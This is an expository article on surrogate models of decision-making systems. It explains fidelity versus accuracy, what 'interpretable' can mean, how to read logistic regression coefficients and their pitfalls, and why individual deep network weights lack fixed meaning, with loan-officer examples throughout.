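# Rule summaries, logistic regression coefficients and deep network weights as descriptions of how a system decides

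## Describing a decision-making system with rules, coefficients or a network

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people study in place of a decision-making system. The system can be a person, an institution or a program, such as a bail magistrate, a bank's credit model, a game-playing agent or a language model. The surrogate can be a short list of if-then rules. It can also be a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and turns the total into a probability, or a neural network, which chains many such sums together. People build surrogates to predict what a system will do next, to check what it relies on, or to explain a decision to the person it affects.

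A surrogate describes the system's *policy*, the mapping from what the system observes to what it decides. Two systems with the same policy can work quite differently inside. For example, a clerk with a printed table and a program trained on ten years of files might refuse exactly the same people.

### A loan officer and three surrogates

Take a loan officer who sees two facts about every applicant: yearly income *I*, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the number *M* of missed payments. An analyst has a record of the officer's past decisions and fits three surrogates to it (the numbers here are invented). The first is a rule summary:

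- refuse if M ≥ 2;
- otherwise approve if I ≥ 3;
- otherwise refuse.

The order matters, since the income test applies only to people who got past the first line. The second surrogate is a logistic regression:

log-odds of approval = −1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·M

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. A value of zero means 50%, and positive values mean more than that. The numbers 0.8 and −1.5 are the *coefficients*. The third surrogate is a small neural network, and all the analyst has to show for it is a grid:

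```
 0.9   −1.4    0.3    1.1
−0.6    0.8    1.2   −0.7
 0.5    0.7   −2.0   −0.9
                     −1.2
```

Each of the first three rows gives the numbers for one *hidden unit*, an intermediate quantity that the network computes between input and output. For each row, the network multiplies income by the first number and missed payments by the second, adds the two products and the third number, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. It then multiplies by the fourth number. The sum of the three results, minus 1.2, is the log-odds of approval.

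An applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment has I = 3 and M = 1. Under the rules, this applicant is approved. The regression gives log-odds of −1 + 2.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, or a probability of 47.5%, so an analyst who counts anything above 50% as an approval would classify the applicant as refused. In the network, the hidden units have values of 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give log-odds of 0.24 and a probability of 56%.

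This near miss could be due to the particular numbers used, but the rules and the regression also treat missed payments differently. The rules reject any applicant with two missed payments, while the regression lets enough income make up for them. An applicant with an income of $80,000 and two missed payments has a 92% chance of approval under the regression and none under the rules. Finding out which description is closer requires comparing both with the officer's decisions.

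### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate makes the same decision as the system. It is easily confused with *accuracy*, which is how often a model's predictions match the true outcome, such as whether a loan applicant would repay.

Suppose the analyst somehow learns which of 100 past applicants would have repaid, and the officer judged 70 of them correctly. A surrogate that reproduces all 100 decisions has a fidelity of 100% but an accuracy of 70%, because it repeats the officer's 30 mistakes. Suppose the analyst then fits another model directly to repayment, and it is right about 80 applicants, sharing 10 of its 20 mistakes with the officer. This model disagrees with the officer on 30 applicants, because the officer alone was wrong about 20 and the model alone was wrong about 10. Its accuracy is therefore 80% and its fidelity 70%. A bank that wants good loans should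 prefer this second model, but a regulator who wants to know how the officer treats people needs the surrogate, because it reproduces the officer's mistakes.

In real data, too, a surrogate can match a network's predictions more closely than it matches the true outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The paper measured fit with R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, while the network scored 0.87 on the true costs. The surrogate also predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them, which scored 0.78.

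Part of the reason is mathematical. If the network had predicted the average cost correctly for every kind of person, its best linear surrogate would have been the same as the best linear model of the costs, apart from sampling noise. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 therefore looks like error passed from the network to the surrogate. This result comes from one network and one dataset, so the size of the gap may differ for others.

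In a second test, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the richest tenth. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both. The surrogate's errors were larger than the network's in the middle range but smaller in the richest tenth, so fidelity did not show which model was more accurate.

A useless surrogate can also have high fidelity. If the officer approves 95 applicants in 100, a surrogate that approves everybody reaches 95%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes one remedy, which is to compute fidelity separately for each kind of decision. The surrogate that approves everybody then scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

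A surrogate can match a system's predictions almost perfectly and still rely on different inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it. Rudin argues that the linear model therefore could not show whether COMPAS itself used race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when open language models can stand in for closed ones, also found that agreement in predictions did not imply agreement on which inputs mattered.

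### What "interpretable" can mean

People usually prefer rules or coefficients to a network because they consider them "interpretable". Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this word has no agreed meaning, and distinguished three properties that people often conflate when they call a model transparent.

One is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work out the output by hand in reasonable time. All three loan surrogates are simulatable, including the network, which needs only nine multiplications. A decision tree with thousands of branches may require only ten questions for any one applicant, so Lipton suggests the property may have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the length of a single calculation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable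 models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton's second property, *decomposability*, requires each part of the model to have its own meaning. The rule "Refuse if M ≥ 2" has one, and so does a deduction of 1.5 for every missed payment. The 0.7 in the third row of the grid has none, because it makes missed payments raise an unnamed quantity. The inputs must have meanings too, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed data. Even when a part seems to have a plain meaning, that meaning can depend on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

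The third property, which Lipton calls *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that the usual methods for training deep networks would work on a new problem. Such a guarantee gives some reassurance to an engineer who has to retrain a model every month, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know why a particular loan application was rejected.

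The human loan officer has none of these properties. An officer can give reasons afterwards, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a refused applicant who wants either to make a stronger application next time or to contest a false premise. A reason that merely sounds plausible would not help the applicant do either.

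Because a model can have some of these properties without the others, linear models are not always more readable than networks. Lipton had already made this argument in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post for the data-science site KDnuggets, using the example of a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs. If the regression in the loan example had 2,000 inputs instead of two, and each multiplication took five seconds, working through one applicant would take nearly three hours, compared with about a minute for the 13 numbers in the grid. Every coefficient in the large regression would still have its label, but the evidence for one refusal might be scattered across hundreds of them, and a summary of the largest few could leave out most of it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) also concedes that when hundreds or thousands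 of inputs contribute significantly to a linear model's prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to see why it came out as it did.

Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered inputs to match a deep network's performance. The engineer then keeps a well-understood training procedure but gives up meaningful inputs. This does not make large networks readable, because the comparison favours the network only when it is tiny. A network with millions of weights is far harder to work out by hand than any regression a bank would use.

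### Readable models and readable copies

A lender might use the formula −1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·M to make its decisions, in which case the coefficients are the policy and there is no question of how faithfully they describe it. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Alternatively, an analyst might fit the formula to the decisions of an officer who has never seen it. The coefficients then summarise what the officer tends to do, with some error from the fit.

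Rudin favors the first arrangement wherever the stakes are high, and disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. The argument against the second is that a surrogate would make the system unnecessary if the two always agreed. If they agree 90% of the time, the surrogate is wrong about one case in ten, and its reader may have no way to know which. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations. That name seems right for all three loan surrogates, but it is not a reason to do without them, because the bank can't swap the officer for a readable program before studying how the officer has been deciding.

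Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put the task of building a surrogate into one expression. Call the system *h*. From some class of readable models, choose the model *g* that minimises

L(g, h) + λ·R(g)

Here L measures how far *g* departs from *h*, R measures how complicated *g* is, and λ sets how much departure the analyst will accept for a simpler *g*. The expression does not include true outcomes, so a surrogate can score perfectly on it while copying every mistake *h* makes.

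Most surrogates match the system only approximately, and the analyst checks them on a finite set of cases, but some are exact. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that turns a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, into a single tree with the same output for every possible input. The method finds the smallest such tree, which is computationally hard, and even that tree may be too large to read. The method also needs the forest's complete specification, and nobody has an equivalent specification for a loan officer.

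### Global and local surrogates

All three loan surrogates are *global*: each is meant to describe the policy for every applicant. A *local* surrogate describes it only in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It starts from the case in question, generates many variations of it, and asks the system for its output on each. It then fits a linear model *g* with only a few inputs, chosen to make this sum small:

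Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f* is the system, *z* runs over the variations, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets further from the original case, so errors on distant variations hardly count.

Suppose the officer follows the rule summary exactly. Near an applicant with an income of $60,000 and three missed payments, small changes in either input don't alter the decision, because all similar applicants have at least two missed payments. A local surrogate there gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. Near an applicant with an income of $30,000 and no missed payments, a slightly lower income flips the decision but a single missed payment does not, so a local surrogate gives all the weight to income. The global regression uses the same coefficients, 0.8 and −1.5, for both applicants. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth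 away distinct regimes. It is also a mistake to treat a local surrogate as a description of the whole policy, because anyone who saw only the first applicant's coefficients would conclude that the officer ignores income.

Local surrogates are good at showing when an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

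The method requires a system that can produce outputs for as many invented cases as needed. In one of their timing tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a single prediction, which took a laptop under three seconds. A loan officer would not assess thousands of invented applications, and an analyst studying the officer's decisions usually has only those made about real applicants.

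## What the mathematics lets a reader take from a logistic regression coefficient

A logistic regression adds up its inputs, so a reader can take one coefficient out of the formula and work out what it does. In the loan example, the log-odds of approval are −1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·M. To see the effect of one more missed payment, write the formula for M + 1, write it again for M with the same income, and subtract:

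[−1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·(M + 1)] − [−1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·M] = −1.5

Income cancels out, so one more missed payment lowers the log-odds by 1.5 for every applicant. The log-odds are the logarithm of the *odds* of approval, p/(1 − p), so this multiplies the odds by e^−1.5, or about 0.22. Statisticians call this multiplier an *odds ratio*. For income it is e^0.8, so each extra $10,000 multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

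The change in probability does depend on the applicant:

| Income | Missed payments | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| $30,000 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.20 | 0.168 |
| $60,000 | 0 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 0.978 |
| $60,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 0.909 |

The extra missed payment multiplies the odds by 0.22 in both cases, but it lowers the first applicant's probability by 31 percentage points and the second's by only 7. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Its slope at probability p is the coefficient times p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter of the coefficient in size. One more missed payment therefore can't lower anyone's probability by more than 37.5 percentage points.

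The same reading applies to a regression that describes a language model. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) fitted one to predict whether models answered financial questions correctly, and reports a coefficient of 0.332 for the number of reasoning steps. Each extra step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.39. This would raise a model's probability of answering correctly from 50% to 58%, but from 90% to only 93%. Getting from the coefficient to these probabilities takes several calculations, and *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can do them.

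*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes how an outsider could reverse the calculation and extract a clinical model's coefficients from its outputs alone. The outsider enters two cases that differ in one input, converts both probabilities to log-odds, and divides the difference in log-odds by the difference in the input. For the first two rows of the table, this gives −1.6 − (−0.1) = −1.5. The method needs precise outputs. If the bank rounded the probabilities in the last two rows to 98% and 91%, the answer would be −1.58. If the outputs are exact and the inputs can vary separately, only one set of coefficients is possible.

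### When the data determine the coefficients

An analyst who has only past decisions must estimate the coefficients. The usual method is to choose the values that make the recorded decisions most probable. This estimation problem has a single finite solution under two conditions.

The first condition is that no input is an exact combination of the others. Suppose every applicant had 12 payments due, and the file lists both missed payments, M, and on-time payments, T = 12 − M. Then −1 − 1.5·M equals −31 + M + 2.5·T for every applicant. The coefficient for missed payments is negative in the first version and positive in the second, and no amount of data could show which is right.

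The other condition is that no combination of inputs perfectly separates the approvals from the refusals. If the officer approved everyone with fewer than two missed payments and refused everyone else, the formula b·(1.5 − M) fits better as b increases. It gives an applicant with one missed payment a 73% chance of approval when b = 2 and 99.3% when b = 10, and no finite b is best. One-sided separation also causes this problem. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, note that with a single yes/no input the estimate is undefined if either group's proportion is 0 or 1, as it would be if the officer had refused every applicant with a past bankruptcy. This matters especially for surrogates, because a system that follows strict rules is likely to produce such data.

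Software often avoids both problems by adding a penalty for large coefficients. This gives one finite estimate, but its size depends partly on the penalty strength the analyst chose. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which uses a four-input logistic regression to predict misalignment from training data, checks for these problems before interpreting any coefficient. It reports no separation, a largest coefficient of 2.8 and 143 recorded events per input, far above the usual minimum of ten.

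### Units

If the analyst measures income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the income coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.08, but the predicted probabilities stay the same. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* gives an odds ratio of 1.449 per ten years of age in a model of high blood sugar. For a single year, the odds ratio would be 1.04.

The coefficients 0.8 per $10,000 of income and −1.5 per missed payment are in different units, so their sizes alone don't show which input matters more. Analysts often *standardise* the inputs by measuring each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely its values spread. If incomes at one branch have a standard deviation of $25,000 and missed payments one of 0.8, the standardised coefficients are 2.0 and −1.2, so income has the larger one. At another branch, where incomes have a standard deviation of only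 $10,000, the same formula gives income a standardised coefficient of 0.8. The ratio of the original coefficients doesn't depend on the sample. Since 1.5/0.8 = 1.875, one missed payment changes the formula's result as much as a $18,750 drop in income at either branch.

### Correlated inputs

Nearly duplicate inputs cause a milder version of the first uniqueness problem. Suppose the file also contains taxable income J, which never differs from I by more than $100. Replacing 0.8·I with 3.8·I − 3·J changes no applicant's probability by more than one percentage point, but it makes taxable income appear to count heavily against applicants. Small chance variations in the data determine which version the fitted formula is closer to. In linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two inputs makes the margin of error on each of their coefficients about seven times as wide as it would be if they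 were uncorrelated, and logistic regression behaves similarly.

In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found with physics data that coefficients can vary widely from sample to sample and take opposite signs for physically similar inputs, even when the model predicts well. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 inputs, many of them near-duplicates, such as the mean and the weighted mean of the same atomic property. Penalizing large coefficients made the coefficients more stable, but their pattern could still shift with the strength of the penalty while the predictions hardly changed. An analyst therefore can't tell from good predictions which pattern to believe.

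In the loan example, the data do determine the sum of the two income coefficients. Raising both income figures by $10,000 adds 0.8 to the log-odds in either version, so an analyst can still interpret the two coefficients together.

### Missing interactions

The regression applies the same −1.5 to every applicant because its formula gives each input one fixed coefficient. An *interaction* exists when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The rule summary contains one, since income counts only for applicants with fewer than two missed payments. The regression fits a single income coefficient to these applicants and the rest together.

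*Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) uses data from a survey in Newcastle in the early 1970s that recorded which women smoked, and a follow-up that recorded who had died within 20 years. The odds of death were 1.62 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers among women under 65, and 1.02 times as high among older women. A logistic regression without an interaction between smoking and age group gives both groups an odds ratio of 1.54, which is close to the younger women's figure because there were 1,072 of them and only 242 older women.

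The gap between 1.62 and 1.02 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). But when Kenah compared risk ratios, meaning the smokers' probability of death divided by the non-smokers', the difference between the age groups was much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.01). Whether a model needs an interaction therefore depends on its scale. Statistical Horizons' *In Defense of Logit* counts this in favour of logistic regression, because linear models of yes/no outcomes tend to show interactions that a logistic model would not need.

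Adding an interaction makes the coefficients harder to interpret. If the loan formula included the term −0.3·I·M, one more missed payment would change the log-odds by −1.5 − 0.3·I, which is −2.4 at an income of $30,000 and −3.3 at $60,000. The −1.5 alone would describe only an applicant with no income. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025) also warns that the coefficients of single inputs lose their usual interpretation once a logistic model includes interactions.

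### Association and cause

The Newcastle data also show that the sign of a coefficient can mislead a reader about causes. Within 20 years, 24% of the smokers died, compared with 31% of the non-smokers. A model that leaves out age therefore gives smoking a coefficient of −0.38 (an odds ratio of 0.68), as if smoking protected people. But only 8% of the smokers were 65 or older, compared with 26% of the non-smokers. Adding age to the model changes the coefficient to +0.43.

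Whether a coefficient describes a cause depends largely on whether the formula makes the decisions or only approximates them. If the bank decides by the formula, entering one more missed payment lowers the log-odds by exactly 1.5. If the analyst fitted the formula to the officer's records, the officer may be reacting to something that tends to accompany missed payments, such as a colleague's note that never reached the file. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) treats the signs of its own logistic regression coefficients only as associations given the other inputs. A causal reading of a fitted formula needs strong assumptions about what is missing, or an experiment that sets the inputs at random, as researchers can do with language models.

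### Leaving out an unrelated input

Age distorted the smoking coefficient because it was related to smoking. But in logistic regression, leaving out an input shrinks the other coefficients even when that input is unrelated to the others, a property called *non-collapsibility*. In linear regression, leaving out an unrelated input does not shift the other coefficients, apart from sampling noise.

Suppose that half of a bank's applicants have a guarantor, and that existing customers are equally common among those with and without one. For new customers, the log-odds of approval are −2 without a guarantor and 2 with one. Being an existing customer adds 2 to the log-odds in both groups.

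| Applicants | New customers approved | Existing customers approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| Guarantor | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 points |
| Both groups pooled | 50.0% | 74.1% | 24.1 points |

An analyst without data on guarantors sees only the last row. The log-odds for 50% are 0 and those for 74.1% are 1.05, so the regression gives existing customers a coefficient of 1.05, although the true value is 2 for every applicant. More data would not fix this, because pooling averages the probabilities. Log-odds are not a linear function of probability, so the log-odds of the average probability differ from the average of the log-odds.

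The pooled coefficient shrinks more when the missing input matters more. It is 1.67 with baselines of −1 and 1, and 0.23 with baselines of −4 and 4. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) give an example in which an odds ratio of 10 at every value of a second input becomes about 1.6 once they average over that input. They trace the effect to the bend in the logistic curve that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

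The differences in probability behave better. The pooled figure of 24.1 points is exactly the average of 38.1 and 10.1.

### Comparing coefficients between models

Non-collapsibility was already well known in medical statistics when Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, warned that sociologists were overlooking it. Mood simulated 1,000 datasets in which one input had a true coefficient of 1, then left out a second, unrelated input. The estimate fell to 0.95 when the missing input had a coefficient of 0.5, to 0.84 when it had 1, and to 0.61 when it had 2. Mood concluded that researchers cannot straightforwardly treat coefficients as effects or compare them across models with different inputs, across groups, or over time.

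Researchers often check for confounding, the kind of distortion that age caused in the Newcastle data, by adding an input and seeing whether the coefficient of interest changes by more than 10%. This check is unreliable because the change mixes confounding with non-collapsibility, as Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) showed with simulations in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. The two effects can cancel, so a coefficient that barely changes does not prove that the input was harmless to leave out.

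Comparing coefficients over time can also mislead. In simulations for *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026), the true coefficient of a treatment was always 1, but the fitted odds ratios rose from one period to the next because patients came to differ less in another respect. A bank could likewise wrongly conclude that an officer's policy had changed if the applicants became more alike in something the records omit.

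Later replies accepted Mood's mathematics but disputed what follows from it. Buis (2015) argued in a conference talk, *Logistic regression*, that a probability is always relative to the information in a model. Adding an input therefore yields a different probability rather than a better estimate of the old one, and the coefficients should change too. But Buis agreed that comparing coefficients across models with different inputs is a problem. Kuha and Mills gave an invented example in which a treatment has an odds ratio of 2.00 among men, 2.00 among women and 1.86 for both groups combined. They considered each ratio correct for its own population.

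Kuha and Mills also separate this issue from one about hidden quantities. Suppose two officers each form a private impression of an applicant, equal to −1 + 0.8·I − 1.5·M plus random variation, and approve the applicant when it is above zero. If the second officer's impressions vary twice as much, a regression on that officer's decisions gives coefficients of 0.4 and −0.75. The second officer gives missed payments the same weight as the first but is more erratic, and yes/no decisions alone cannot distinguish this from caring less about missed payments. The smaller coefficients still correctly describe how approvals depend on the file, because the second officer's approvals respond less to it. Someone describing a policy usually wants to know this dependence, so on this point the reply seems stronger than the warning, though the warning still holds for two surrogates with different inputs.

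In a follow-up also called *Logistic regression*, Mood (2017) said that the criticism had always concerned how people read coefficients, and that the model itself was fine. Mood also shows that a coefficient is roughly the average change in probability per unit of the input, divided by the outcome variance that the model leaves unexplained. Suppose a bank approves half its applicants, which makes the total variance 0.25, and a one-unit increase in some input raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points on average. The input's coefficient is about 0.4 if the model explains almost none of the variance and 0.8 if it explains half. For comparing groups, Long and Mustillo (2021), in *Using Predictions and Marginal Effects to Compare Groups in Regression Models*, recommend using predicted probabilities, which avoids the problem of scale.

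### Which readings survive

Fewer of these problems affect a coefficient's sign than its size. Mood points out that leaving out an unrelated input shrinks a coefficient towards zero but never changes its sign. Leaving out a related input can reverse the sign, as leaving out age did for smoking. Sampling error can also make the sign uncertain. In *Alignment Forecasting*, the smallest of the four standardised coefficients is −0.19. Its sign looked secure when the analysis treated every observation as independent (p = 0.003), but not after the analysis allowed for similarities within each dataset (p = 0.086).

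A reader can compare the sizes of coefficients within one model, provided that the analyst states the units and the inputs are not near-duplicates. Omitting an input unrelated to the others shrinks all the coefficients by roughly the same factor, as does erratic judgement, so their ratios barely change. In the example above, one officer's coefficients are half the size of the other's, but for both officers one missed payment offsets $18,750 of income.

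Anyone with the three numbers −1, 0.8 and −1.5 can calculate exactly what the regression will give for any applicant, including one who is not in the data. This holds whatever else is in doubt, because the calculation depends only on the model.

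## Why the same reading fails for the weights of a deep network

In the loan regression, one more missed payment lowers the log-odds by 1.5, whatever the applicant's income. A weight in a deep network has no such fixed effect, because the network replaces negative totals with zero between its layers, and which totals are negative depends on all the inputs together.

Suppose a bank compares the income that applicants state on the form, x₁, with the income on their tax record, x₂. A network with two hidden units can compute the gap between them:

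```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
gap = h₁ + h₂
```

With a stated income of 5 and a recorded income of 3 (in tens of thousands of dollars), the units output 2 and 0. Swapping the incomes gives 0 and 2. The gap is 2 in both cases, and in general it is |x₁ − x₂|.

If the recorded income is 3 and the stated income rises from 5 to 6, the gap between them grows from 2 to 3. If the recorded income is 8, the same rise shrinks the gap from 3 to 2. The effect of the stated income, x₁, changes sign depending on the recorded income, x₂, so no single number can describe it.

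A quick reading of the weights would wrongly suggest that stated income has no effect. Stated income enters the first unit, h₁, with a weight of 1 and the second, h₂, with a weight of −1, and both units feed the output with a weight of 1. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the results gives 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0. This would be correct if the network kept negative values, because h₁ and h₂ would then always cancel.

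A reader can still get coefficients out of a network for one case at a time. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network is an ordinary linear formula. For the loan applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment, all three hidden units are above zero, so the income coefficient is 0.9·1.1 + (−0.6)·(−0.7) + 0.5·(−0.9) = 0.96. Other applicants have different coefficients:

| Income | Missed payments | Units above zero | Income coefficient | Missed-payment coefficient |
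|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | all three | 0.96 | −2.73 |
| $60,000 | 1 | first and third | 0.54 | −2.17 |
| $10,000 | 2 | second only | 0.42 | −0.56 |

Three units have eight on/off combinations, few enough to list. Fifty have about a quadrillion, although a network with few inputs can reach only some of them.

### The same function as a regression and as rules

Now suppose the bank records only whether the form shows a job (x₁ = 1) and whether the tax record shows one (x₂ = 1), and flags an application when the two disagree. On these inputs |x₁ − x₂| is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise:

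| Form | Tax record | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

A logistic regression fitted to these four cases gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. At the best fit, the average predicted probability must match the actual share of flags, which is half, both overall and among the cases where each input is 1. Predicting 50% for every case meets these conditions with both coefficients at zero. This is the only best fit, and it is finite, so the zeros don't come from a failed estimate. Someone reading them would conclude that neither document matters, although together they decide every case. If some of the four cases were more common than others, the coefficients would usually move away from zero, but no choice of coefficients could reproduce all four decisions.

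Adding an interaction solves the problem, since x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ equals |x₁ − x₂| on these inputs. But the analyst has to think to include it, and 20 inputs form 190 possible pairs. Because the decisions now follow the formula perfectly, the estimated coefficients also grow without limit.

A rule summary needs no such repair:

- flag if the form shows a job and the tax record does not;
- flag if the tax record shows a job and the form does not;
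- otherwise do not flag.

This matches every decision, but rule summaries are not always this short. If the bank flagged applications in which an odd number of ten yes/no facts were true, describing when it flags would take 512 rules with ten conditions each. A network could make the same decisions with ten hidden units.

### Many sets of weights for one function

The two hidden units in the gap network can change places. A programmer who writes x₂ − x₁ first and x₁ − x₂ second gets a different grid of weights but the same gap. The programmer can also multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

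gap = 0.1·max(0, 10·x₁ − 10·x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output stays the same because max(0, 10z) is always 10 times max(0, z). But a reader who judged importance by the size of the weights would now think the first unit responds to income ten times as strongly as the second.

The loan network's weights can also change without affecting its output. The first row of its grid could be 9, −14, 3 and 0.11 instead of 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and 1.1, and the three rows could be in any of six orders. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), a layer of d hidden units has d! orderings (3.6 million for ten units), and each unit has a scaling factor that can be any positive number.

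The inputs of a regression are measured on known scales, but nothing outside the network sets the scale of a hidden unit. So the queries that would reveal a regression's coefficients can't show whether a weight in the gap network is 1 or 10.

The weights of a language model can vary even more without changing its output. Its attention layers work out how much each word should draw on each other word by computing two lists of numbers, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, that in the standard design you can mix the entries of the first list in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the second without changing the sum. If each list has 64 entries, this leaves 64², or 4,096, numbers free to vary.

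Reordering and rescaling are not always the only freedom in a simple network either. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that every setting of the weights has others arbitrarily close to it for which these two changes are the only ones possible. But there are exceptions, such as this pair:

```
max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6
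max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10
```

Both formulas give the same result for all inputs (for example, −6 when both inputs are zero), but every input weight has the opposite sign in the second. Behaviour therefore doesn't always determine even the sign of a weight. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which this extra freedom became more likely in deeper networks and less likely in wider ones.

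These symmetries make a single weight meaningless, but a whole unit may still be readable. In every version of the gap network, one unit has incoming weights for the two incomes that are equal in size and opposite in sign, and its incoming weight for x₁ times its outgoing weight is 1. An analyst can also adopt a convention before comparing two networks, such as scaling every unit's incoming weights to the same overall length.

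### Units without names

A reader can easily name both units in the gap network: the first is how much the form overstates income, and the second is how much it understates income. The reader has to supply these names because a network's file has only positions and numbers for its hidden units. In a large network, someone has to guess what a unit stands for from the cases that turn it on.

A single unit in a deep network may respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*. In one often-cited example, a unit in an image-recognition network responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars (*AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Hindustan Times, October 2026).

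One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. A small example shows how three concepts can fit into two units. Treat the values of the two units as a point on a plane, and give each concept an arrow from the centre, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
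| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a concept back, the network multiplies the two units' values by that concept's row and adds the products. When only A is present, the units are 1 and 0, so the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero gives the correct result of 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are both present, the units are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and both units are zero, the same as when no concept is present. The arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

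Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements from artificial data. They trained a network to store five concepts in two units. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare and equally important, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. They also trained networks to compute absolute values, which takes the same pair of units as the gap network, and found that networks could overlap these calculations too.

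In the table, the first unit's value changes with every concept, so no single name fits it. But a mixed unit doesn't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that rotating the arrows can also produce mixed units. If two units store two concepts, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both units respond to both concepts even though the arrows are at right angles and so don't overlap. The review adds that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from their small networks to real ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

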